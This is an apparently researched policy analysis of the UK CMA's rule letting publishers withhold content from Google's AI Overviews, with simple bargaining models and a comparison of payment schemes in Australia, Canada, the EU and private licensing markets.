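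### What Google had delivered by December 2026

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the rule and has until 3 March 2027 to provide page-level control. In June, before either deadline, it began testing the switch with a limited number of British sites. The switch covers Discover as well as AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site CBINEWS.

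Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* that the switch and the new reports on AI answers were available to site owners worldwide by 1 September. Both are in Search Console, Google's free service for site owners. An owner registers a site there as a "property" and can register part of it, such as a directory, as a smaller property. In October Google added an explanation of when the smaller property's AI setting overrides the larger one's, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. A publisher should therefore be able to withhold one directory while leaving the rest of its site in AI answers.

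When the switch appeared in June, publishers still lacked the click figures they needed to decide whether to use it (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). At the end of August, all sites got reports that tracked their appearances in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide*). Google added clicks on 1 December, two days before the deadline, along with groups of related queries and each site's share of appearances (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

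Google had therefore released a working opt-out and the main engagement figures by the deadline. Full compliance also depends on less visible duties, such as those covering how Google handles withheld pages during fine-tuning. The CMA will have to check these using Google's reports and internal records.

Outside the UK, publishers can use the same switch, but the British rule does not require Google to keep offering it to them. If Google withdrew the switch in the United States, for example, American publishers would only have the right to keep their content out of AI answers shown in the UK.

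### The CMA's estimates of costs and benefits

The CMA argued that publishers who cannot keep their content out of AI answers earn less from their work and so have less to invest in it, which leaves users with less high-quality material to read. It cited a 2018 report on the British press, which found that falling revenue had led to cuts in front-line journalism. The report predates AI answers, so it supports the link between income and reporting but does not show that AI answers have already reduced output.

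The CMA also expected the rule to help competition, because clearer controls could reduce Google's advantage over other AI companies in getting publishers' material. Publishers block OpenAI's training crawler more often than they use Google-Extended, and several said that uncertainty about how Google-Extended works had influenced their decision.

The CMA judged whether the benefits would exceed the costs by calculating what would happen if the rule supported just 0.2% of publishers' digital revenue and 0.2% of the web content people read.

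| | Amount affected | Estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for UK publishers | 0.2% of £3.5 billion to £9 billion | £6 million to £17 million |
| Value to UK users beyond what they pay | 0.2% of web content viewed outside the largest platforms | £26 million to £94 million |
| Total benefit | | £32 million to £111 million |
| Direct cost to Google | | Up to £40 million |

The value to users is the less certain of the two benefits. The CMA started from an academic estimate that British users get £33 billion to £121 billion a year in value from online content beyond what they pay for it. It cut that estimate by the share of time people spend on the 12 largest platforms and adjusted it for inflation. The underlying data date from 2011.

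The CMA averaged the benefits over four years and the cost over five. If the benefits were also averaged over five years, they would be about £26 million to £89 million a year. The rule would then need to support between 0.1% and 0.3% of revenue and content to cover its maximum cost.

That is a low threshold, but the 0.2% is an assumption about how well the rule will work, not a forecast based on evidence. The CMA calculated that supporting 0.2% of revenue would mean protecting about 0.7% of the visits publishers get from Google Search. If hardly any publishers opt out and Google doesn't change its behaviour, the benefit could be close to zero. Some visits might also move from one publisher to another without increasing the total.

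Google said the CMA had overstated the benefits, while other respondents thought it had left some out. The CMA conceded that it could not quantify the benefits precisely but maintained that they were potentially very large.

The estimates also assume that AI answers remain about as useful as before. The CMA reasoned that Google can usually replace a withheld page because its index is so large, and that it could pay for important sources it cannot replace. But if so many publishers left that overviews disappeared, users would lose some convenience. Another internal Google experiment found that people had to rephrase their searches less often when they saw overviews. The CMA did not publish the size of this effect, but the finding is stronger evidence of a benefit to users than the satisfaction survey in Agarwal and Sen's study, which found no difference.

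### Why the CMA did not require separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted the CMA to order Google to use separate crawlers, so that they would not have to rely on it to honour a setting after copying their pages. One proposal was for three crawlers, one each for search indexing, AI training and grounding. At a CMA meeting in February, several participants doubted that an opt-out would work and called for separate crawlers, according to *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age*, a submission to the CMA.

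The CMA judged the two remedies comparably effective. Even with separate crawlers, Google would have a copy of each page for its search index, so the CMA would still need to check that Google didn't pass that copy to its AI systems.

The CMA rejected crawler separation because of the cost. Google estimated its direct cost at more than £150 million a year, though it said its figures were only a rough guide. The CMA checked this with its own calculations, which assumed that a second crawler would increase Google's crawling by 30%, a figure based on the activity of OpenAI's crawlers. Websites would then pay at least £25 million to £50 million more a year to send pages to Google, although publishers that blocked the new crawler would avoid this extra cost. Google's electricity bill would rise by roughly £30 million to £45 million.

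Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites and sells tools for controlling crawlers, argued that a separate AI crawler would not be technically difficult because Google already runs several crawlers. It said sites that blocked the AI crawler would get less traffic from Google's crawlers, and other sites would see little change. A publishers' association added that Microsoft and OpenAI already use separate crawlers. But Microsoft told the CMA that requiring separate crawlers would be disproportionate.

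The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers are a poor guide to the cost of a second crawler covering the whole web. In May 2025, Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to websites, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its remaining crawlers made 4.3%.

The CMA is probably right that separation would cost more, but its conclusion that the two remedies are equally effective is harder to accept. A publisher that can refuse a crawler at its server can act immediately and use outside tools to block it or charge for access. A publisher using Google's settings depends on Google's design and timetable. The CMA hopes to narrow this difference by requiring the controls to be "effective and efficient". Even separation would not solve the larger problem that Google can write its answer from other sites.

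### What happens when one publisher leaves

Suppose ten similar sites share the clicks from 1,000 searches that show an overview. Based on the experiment's figures, they would get 344 clicks from the ordinary results and 26 from the links in the overview, or 37 each. Without the overview, they would get 620 clicks, or 62 each.

Assume that Google can write an equally good overview from any of the ten sites and removes the overview only when all ten have opted out. Assume also that, while the overview is there, its links always bring 26 clicks in total, shared among the sites still in it, and the ordinary results bring 344.

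| Sites that have opted out | Clicks for each site still in the overview | Clicks for each site that has opted out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | – |
| One | 37.3 | 34.4 |
| Five | 39.6 | 34.4 |
| Nine | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| All ten | – | 62.0 |

If only one site leaves, it loses 2.6 clicks, or 7% of its total, and its competitors gain slightly. If all ten leave, each gains 25 clicks. The sites therefore face a collective-action problem.

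Even an agreement to leave together would be fragile. Once nine sites have left, the tenth gets 60.4 clicks if it stays and 62 if it leaves, so a small payment from Google could keep it. Yet each of the other nine gets 27.6 more clicks if it leaves. With eleven or more equal sites, the last one would get more clicks by staying, even without a payment. This is one reason publishers are interested in bargaining jointly.

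Different assumptions could change these results. Some people who would have clicked a site's link in the overview might click its ordinary result instead, so the site would lose fewer clicks by leaving. Google might also stop showing an overview before every source had left. If it did so after five of the ten sites had left, the fifth would gain about 23 clicks by leaving. The figures are also averages for American desktop users, so they may not fit a particular publisher.

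### When exclusive content changes the result

A publisher that Google cannot replace has a much better reason to leave. If a site is the only source for an answer and Google drops the overview when it withdraws, clicks per 1,000 searches rise from about 370 to 620. For every 26 clicks a site risks by leaving, it gains 250 if the overview disappears. Most publishers cannot be sure that the overview will disappear, but leaving is worthwhile on average if the chance is more than about 9%, assuming that the site gets the same share of clicks from the overview as from the ordinary results.

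Few news stories stay exclusive for long, which limits what a newspaper gains by opting out. If only the local newspaper knows what the swimming pool repairs would cost, opting out may stop Google from including the figure in its answer. But another site can lawfully repeat the figure in its own words. Google can then take it from that site, and the newspaper that did the reporting gets no link in the overview. A large collection of product tests or first-hand discussions is harder to copy in this way, so its owner has more to gain from opting out.

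Page-level control could help newspapers by letting them withhold only their exclusive articles. Its value depends largely on how quickly it works, since an exclusive may last only a few hours. Google told the CMA that requiring the control to work quickly would be disproportionate. The CMA did not set a time limit but said it would discuss the design with Google.

### Early use and the possibility of further measures

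Liu found that almost no sites opted out in the first eleven weeks, as the calculation above would predict for sites that Google can easily replace. But for most of that time the switch was still being rolled out to site owners, and click figures were not yet available, so early use may understate later demand. Too few sites opted out to estimate reliably how doing so affects traffic.

Better figures should come from Google's compliance reports, which must include the number of publishers using each control. Google must report every six months in the first year and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version. Publishers had asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA chose to rely on Google's reports and its own power to demand evidence.

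The CMA expected the right to withhold content to give Google more reason to pay for content and attribute it well, even if publishers seldom used the right. This is plausible for sources that Google would find hard to replace, but less convincing for most publishers, because the CMA itself thinks Google can usually replace what they withhold. Google has little reason to pay for a newspaper's content if users hardly notice that it is missing.

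Publishers are also likely to remain dependent on Google Search. KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, expected the CMA's proposed rules for Google to change shares of the British search market only slightly. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, supported the CMA's analysis of the harm but warned that delaying a rule on fair terms could leave the imbalance in bargaining power unresolved.

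The right to refuse is still useful. Publishers with distinctive work can keep it out of AI answers, and any publisher can opt out because an answer misrepresents its reporting, even if it loses a few clicks. Publishers also no longer risk losing their ordinary search listings, a threat that had made refusal unrealistic for almost all of them. But Google can still answer questions using other sites' pages, so the right alone cannot restore most of the visits lost to overviews.

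The CMA said in January that the rule would not solve all of publishers' problems but was a precondition for addressing their wider concerns about terms. In June it said it would, if necessary, use other measures to make Google's dealings with publishers fair. It plans to track how many publishers opt out, what happens to their traffic and whether Google makes more deals with them. If few publishers opt out, it will be hard to tell whether they stay because they benefit from AI answers or because they would be worse off leaving while others remained.

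## Proposals to make platforms pay for content

Platforms already pay publishers under several laws and private deals, but few of these pay a publisher more for doing more original work. The British opt-out sets no price. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, said it "doesn't provide a mechanism for monetisation", according to MediaCat's *Study*.

### Why a right to refuse may not produce a price

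Suppose a platform gains V from using a site's content. The site gains B from the same deal before any money changes hands, where B is whatever it would lose by refusing, such as visits. If the platform pays P, it ends up V − P better off and the site ends up B + P better off. With equal bargaining power, both sides gain the same amount, so

V − P = B + P

P = (V − B)/2

The payment is half the amount by which the platform's gain exceeds the site's. This is a simple case of a bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. A site that badly needs a deal for other reasons can't charge as much for it.

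Suppose the content is worth 10 to Google, and the site would lose search visits worth 60 if it refused. The formula gives (10 − 60)/2, or −25, so the site would pay Google 25 rather than lose the deal. Google doesn't charge for listings, so the price is zero. The site accepts because it is 60 better off than if it refused.

If the site can refuse AI uses and keep its search listing, as in Britain, it loses only AI citations worth 1 by refusing. The formula then gives (10 − 1)/2, so the site can ask for 4.5. It can ask for more than before because it has much less to lose, although the content is worth the same to Google. A site with a quarter of the bargaining power instead of half would get a quarter of the combined gain of 11, which is 2.75, with 1 in citations and 1.75 in money.

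Competition among sites can remove most of this payment. Suppose ten similar sites together supply the content worth 10 and share the citations worth 1. If one site leaves, Google can still write a good answer from the other nine and loses only 0.2. The site would lose its citations, worth 0.1, so it can ask for 0.05. Ten separate deals would cost Google 0.5. If the sites bargain as a group, Google would lose the full 10 without a deal, and the payment rises to 4.5, nine times as much.

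The group could get even more if Google had to drop the AI answer when the sites refused. Suppose dropping it would bring back visits worth 6. The sites would then be 5 better off by refusing, even after losing the citations, so B is −5 and the payment is (10 + 5)/2, or 7.5.

### Bargaining codes in Australia and Canada

A bargaining code makes a platform negotiate and provides a way to set the price if the talks fail. Australia's 2021 code let the government designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news publishers. If they could not agree, each side would make a final offer and an arbitrator would choose one. This discourages extreme offers, because the offer closer to what the arbitrator thinks is fair wins. If the arbitrator thinks 5 is fair, a platform's offer of 2 would beat a publisher's demand of 9 but lose to a demand of 7.

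Facebook removed news from its Australian service shortly before the law passed, and won last-minute changes in return for restoring it, according to iTnews' *Australia's landmark media code clears parliament*. The government never designated a platform, because Google and Facebook's owner, now Meta, signed deals voluntarily under the threat of designation. The Nightly's *News media bargaining code* puts these deals at about A$200 million a year; The Nightly's owner, Seven West Media, was one of the recipients. The platforms chose their own partners, and Facebook declined a deal with SBS, a public broadcaster.

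Three years later, Meta declined to renew its deals (Policy Options, 2026). It could avoid the code by dropping news, which was worth little to it, so V in the formula was small. Without a credible threat of arbitration, the payment fell to zero.

Canada's Online News Act, passed in 2023, also uses final-offer arbitration and lets publishers bargain as a group. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August. Canadian outlets lost about 85% of their engagement on the two services, according to a 2024 study by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group.

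Google kept its links to news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, in return for a five-year exemption from the Act's bargaining rules. A non-profit, the Canadian Journalism Collective, distributes the money. According to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), the collective paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses in the first year and began paying out the second year's money in March 2026. News Media Canada, a trade body with 550 member titles, says publishers now receive about C$17,000 per full-time journalist. Most of its titles had received nothing from the deals that Google and Meta made before the Act.

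Canada's approach therefore reached more small publishers than Australia's voluntary deals did. But Google's payment does not depend on how much news it uses. If AI answers drew on twice as many Canadian articles next year, the payment would rise only with inflation.

The Act remains in force, but its future is doubtful because the United States treats it as an obstacle in trade talks. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter the trade union sent to the culture minister on 2 December, objects to reports that the government nearly exempted Meta before the talks broke down in August. In November, Meta told *Politico* that it hoped to restore news in Canada by the end of the year through a trade agreement. In *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026), Heer expects that restoring news this way would mean heavily changing or repealing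 the Act, because he doubts that Meta would allow links it has to pay for.

The minister has not defended the Online News Act very firmly. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026) quotes him as saying that it and a related streaming law "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would". Canada's 2026 budget relies more on public money, with about C$1.5 billion for culture and news, including half a billion in tax credits for journalists' wages. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026) argues that the government has largely given up on making platforms pay.

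### Australia's levy

Australia has tried to fix a weakness in its news bargaining code, which let platforms avoid paying by dropping news. Its new levy, the News Bargaining Incentive, applies whether or not a platform carries news. The levy took effect on 27 August 2026, according to the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) notice *News bargaining incentive*. It already applies to the 2025–26 financial year.

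The levy covers companies with a large search or social media service in Australia and more than A$250 million in local digital advertising revenue. Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn are in scope, according to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026), which gives the rate as 2.5% of that revenue. But KPMG's *Australia* (2026) and JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws*, which set out the terms in more detail, both give 2.75%.

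A platform can reduce the levy by paying publishers directly. Each dollar it pays a large publisher cuts the levy by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one cuts it by A$2. The platform needs deals with at least eight news companies, and its payments to any one company can offset at most a quarter of the levy.

A platform with A$2 billion in relevant revenue would owe A$55 million, but deals with large publishers worth about A$37 million would cancel the charge. Ministers describe the same incentive by saying that a platform without deals pays 50% more (Australian Treasury (2026)). A deal with any one large publisher can reduce the charge by up to A$13.75 million, which takes a payment of about A$9.2 million. Four such deals could therefore cancel the whole charge, and much smaller ones could make up the required eight.

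The limit for each publisher strongly affects who gets the money. The government briefly lowered it from 25% to 17%, which would have spread the largest deals across at least six publishers. It reversed the change after Nine and News Corp, two of the country's biggest news companies, objected, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

If a platform pays the levy instead, the government shares the money among news companies. Ten per cent goes to the news agency Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small organisations. Each company's share of the rest depends mainly on how many editorial workers it employs, including eligible freelancers. Workers at smaller, regional or remote businesses, and at those serving diverse communities, count for 1.2 each (UTS, 2026). Presenters and opinion writers do not count. A company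 that takes the money must keep its number of editorial workers steady for the following year, with some allowance for vacancies outside its control.

According to ChannelNews' *Australia passes new law to make tech giants pay for news*, the Australian government expects deals with platforms to bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year. If platforms pay the levy in full instead, the government expects it to raise A$350 million to A$400 million. When UTS published its analysis in August, nobody knew whether platforms would make deals or pay the levy. NetChoice, an American technology trade group, wants the US government to open a trade investigation. Australia's assistant treasurer replied that the law "would stack up" because it applies to companies from any country (Maguire, 2026, *Australia says Big Tech news tax would withstand US trade probe*).

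KPMG says the levy covers a search engine that uses a language model to summarise results, but not a stand-alone chatbot that answers without searching the internet. Google pays according to its advertising revenue, however much news its answers use, while a chatbot that draws the same readers away from publishers may pay nothing.

### The EU press publishers' right

The EU's 2019 copyright directive requires online services to get a press publisher's permission before reproducing more than very short extracts of its articles. This right lasts for two years after publication and does not cover links. Publishers must give an appropriate share of the resulting income to the journalists and other authors.

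The directive leaves the price to negotiation, and publishers and platforms have often disagreed widely about it. Corint Media, which manages rights for German publishers and broadcasters, sought €420 million from Google for 2022. The following year it accepted an interim payment of €3.2 million a year, Reuters reported.

A right to payment also does little for a publisher that would lose too much by refusing. In the formula, the right alone left B close to 60 for French publishers, while the competition authority's order to negotiate in good faith meant that Google, too, would lose something if it didn't make a deal.

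The right remains in force in late 2026, but no binding decision against Google has settled whether it covers AI Overviews. Even if it does, it excludes most websites because they are not press publishers. It also may not cover an AI answer that reports a newspaper's findings in new words.

### Joint bargaining and collective licences

Because publishers are competitors, they risk breaking competition law if they agree on a price. In the United States, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would let many news publishers negotiate jointly with the largest platforms for a limited period and withhold their content together. Without the right to withhold content, they would have little leverage. A Senate committee approved versions of the bill in 2022 and 2023, but none has become law.

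The exemption could raise the ten sites' 0.5 to 4.5, but only if most of them join and stay in. Each site does better by making a separate deal while the others refuse. A group that covered nearly every news publisher could also ask for too much. Competition authorities usually worry about such groups because sellers with market power charge high prices and restrict supply. The argument for the exemption is that Google already has market power as a buyer, so a group of sellers may bring the price closer to the competitive level.

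Publishers in Britain have formed a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news* describes it as an encouraging sign of coordination. Agreeing on technical standards usually carries less legal risk for publishers than agreeing on prices.

Collective licensing goes further by putting one organisation in charge of selling permission. Music works this way in many countries. A café buys one licence to play songs, and the organisation divides the fees among songwriters according to records or samples of what people play. An AI company could buy one licence covering thousands of websites. In 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans for a licence covering the training of generative AI, and a new American non-profit, the RSL Collective, began recruiting websites for a similar purpose. Both schemes depend on AI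 companies believing that they need a licence.

Small sites would gain most from collective licensing, because one negotiation would replace thousands of separate ones that would cost more than they brought in. Suppose an organisation collects $1 million in licence fees and divides it by how often AI answers use its members' pages. If they use those pages 100 million times, each use earns one cent, and a newspaper whose pages account for two million uses gets $20,000.

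The comparison with music fails when an AI answer combines facts from several pages. A café plays one identifiable recording at a time. If five sites have repeated a newspaper's discovery, an AI answer may draw on any of them, and the fee could go to a site that did no reporting.

Governments can extend a collective licence to owners who have not joined, usually with a right to opt out. They can also create a statutory licence, which lets an AI company use the work without asking but requires it to pay a rate set by law or by a regulator. A statutory licence avoids the negotiation problem, but it takes away the owner's right to refuse, and the regulator must work out what the content is worth, which has been difficult in the French negotiations.

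### A rule that AI use needs prior consent

Under an opt-out rule, an AI company can use a page until the owner objects, whereas a consent rule would require the company to ask first. The EU's copyright directive uses the opt-out approach for commercial text and data mining.

Radsch's Brookings article *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) says that a House of Lords committee and a study for the European Parliament reached conclusions "strikingly convergent" with her own. They agree on much of the problem but differ on the remedy. The Lords committee wants the British government to rule out copyright exceptions for AI training, which would protect an owner's right to refuse. The European study recommends a statutory licence, which in its usual form would remove that right. Neither recommendation is binding. Radsch prefers a statutory licence that publishers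 can opt out of to make their own deals.

Requiring consent would protect owners who never learn about a technical setting or never get around to using it. It would raise the price less than its supporters hope, because an AI company could still make similar sites compete with each other. In the earlier example of ten sites, if nine had refused, a payment worth two clicks per 1,000 searches would be enough to persuade the tenth.

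A powerful platform could also collect consent through its general terms. *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, after Meta changed its terms in October 2026, some publishers feared that having a business account would let Meta scrape the associated website for AI training. Meta revised the wording and said that the terms did not change how it uses crawlers. A consent rule would therefore need to make platforms ask for AI permission separately and bar them from making access to another service depend on it.

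### Licensing deals and pay-per-crawl

AI companies already buy content from some publishers without any special law. The *Wall Street Journal* valued OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp at more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's services, and reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters valued Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. The companies usually keep the terms confidential, so a publisher negotiating a deal may not know what similar content has sold for.

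*Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* summarises a study of this market by the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, based on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups. According to the study, a few well-known publishers make direct deals with large AI companies, others sell through intermediaries, and most receive nothing. The start-ups interviewed profit when publishers buy protection from AI crawlers. The Brookings Institution, which published Radsch's article on the report, discloses that its donors include Google and Microsoft.

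Other evidence supports the finding that most publishers are left out. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told The European (*AI firms are paying millions for journalism*, 2026) that licences for model training go largely to high-profile news sources or to companies that can supply content in bulk, such as Getty Images. Academic publishers may be an exception. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Britain's Publishers Association, which represents the sellers, forecast in a report that all the country's major academic publishers would be in the licensing market by the end of 2026.

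A deal may not bring readers. Radsch writes that publishers with direct deals at first received noticeably more clicks from AI services than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost disappeared, and click rates from AI systems had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

Intermediaries offer smaller sites a way to charge for their content. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, launched as a trial in 2025, lets a site set a price per request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with the price and sends the page only if the crawler agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. TollBit and several other start-ups also sell access on publishers' behalf, and ProRata shares half the revenue from its own AI answers with publishers.

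Charging per request can miss most of an article's value. An AI company that pays one cent to fetch an article once can use the stored copy in 10,000 answers. The site then earns one cent, instead of the $100 it would earn if the company fetched the article for each answer. Payment also depends on keeping out crawlers that don't pay. The share of AI bots that ignore sites' access rules rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute. A site that insists on payment from Googlebot, Google's crawler, will drop out of Google Search.

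The intermediaries could themselves become gatekeepers. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large part of the web, and Microsoft both sells AI products and runs a marketplace for publishers' content. Radsch calls this a "double bind", since publishers may have to seek new income through the companies whose AI products reduced their traffic. She also warns that large technology companies could buy the start-up intermediaries.

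### Objections to making platforms pay

Large publishers tend to get most of the money. This is clearest in private deals, but Australia's levy could have a similar result, since platforms can choose their partners. Parliament rejected amendments from independent and Green members that would have given small publishers a larger share of the levy fund. Sharing money by headcount also gives most of it to large companies, but that is easier to justify if they do most of the reporting, since a company with 500 reporters can get the same amount per reporter as one with five.

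Publishers might also keep the money instead of spending it on journalism. A company that already planned to employ 100 reporters would receive C$1.7 million at Canada's rate without hiring anyone else. But some recipients have spent the money on new work. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, said it used income from its platform deals to hire regional journalists. Australia's new duty to keep editorial staff should prevent the most obvious misuse, but publishers could still give their reporters easier stories.

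Platforms may drop news rather than pay for it, as Meta did in Canada, where publishers lost visits after it removed links. But if Google stopped writing AI answers about news to avoid paying, publishers would probably regain visits, since hiding overviews increased clicks by about two thirds in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A law that makes platforms pay for AI answers but not for links therefore carries less risk for publishers than the Canadian model, although users would lose some convenience if Google withdrew the answers.

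Payments could protect Google from smaller AI competitors. Ten licences at $20 million a year each would cost $200 million a year, which Google could easily afford but a start-up could not. A fee based on revenue or a threshold like Australia's would reduce this problem. Companies that trained their models before a consent rule took effect would still have an advantage over later competitors. For search answers, though, start-ups already pay for some content that Google gets for free, so charging Google could narrow the gap.

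Publishers' dependence on the payer is harder to avoid. Meta argued that Australia's levy would leave journalism reliant on a government-run subsidy, according to AdNews' *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue* (2026). Meta has an interest in defeating the levy, but its refusal to renew the Australian deals shows how quickly platform income can disappear. Agarwal and Sen say licensing could similarly leave publishers financially dependent on Google, and suggest that this may explain why Reddit has hesitated to renew its deal. A public fund protects publishers from a single company's decision, but exposes them to changes of government and to trade negotiations.

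### Which payments reward original work

A payment restores a publisher's incentive only if it rises with the quality of the work, as the earlier example of a flat licence fee showed. A right to payment, an exemption for joint bargaining or a consent rule can help publishers get paid, but none of them guarantees that the payment will rise with quality, which depends on its terms.

| Type of payment | What increases it | Link to original work |
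|---|---|---|
| Flat licence fee | A stronger threat to refuse or sue | Weak until the next negotiation |
| Arbitrator's award | Evidence that the content is worth more to the platform | Moderate, but only when the award is renewed |
| Deal that offsets Australia's levy | A platform's choice of partners | Weak |
| Fund shared by newsroom staff | More journalists | Fairly strong for news; none for other sites |
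| Pay-per-crawl | More requests from crawlers that pay | Moderate for new pages; weak if companies store copies |
| Licence fee shared by use | More answers that draw on the publisher's pages | Strong if the system can identify the original source |

The publisher in the earlier incentive model shows how much the terms of payment can matter. Before it lost 8% of its visits, it took in $200,000, spent $100,000 on its work and had $90,000 in fixed costs, which left a profit of $10,000. A flat fee of $16,400 would keep it open and raise its profit slightly, to about $10,700, but readers would still get work that was 8% weaker. If the payment instead rose in proportion to quality and reached $16,400 at the original level, the publisher would return to that level and make its original profit.

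Paying publishers per journalist reduces the cost of good work. In the model, a subsidy of 8% of a publisher's spending on its work would cancel the effect of losing 8% of its visits. If a Canadian journalist costs C$85,000 a year to employ, the Canadian payment of C$17,000 covers 20% of that. On this measure the payment is more than large enough, at least for publishers whose main cost is reporters. The payment per journalist would shrink if many publishers hired at once, because they share a fixed sum. The wage tax credits in Canada's budget offer a similar incentive at taxpayers' expense.

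The number of journalists a publisher employs is only a rough measure of its original work. A reporter who spends three months on one investigation counts the same as one who rewrites press releases every day, and a site that tests washing machines gets nothing. If fees were shared according to how often content is used, that site could receive some, and work that people ask about would earn more. But an investigation that few people search for would earn little, however valuable it was.

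Payment by use would also have to go to the publishers that produced the information, not just those whose pages Google links to. Google told the CMA that it could not easily identify which sources contribute significantly to an answer. Unless someone solves that problem, a newspaper that spends weeks finding out why a bridge closed could earn less from the answer than a site that copied the explanation an hour later.
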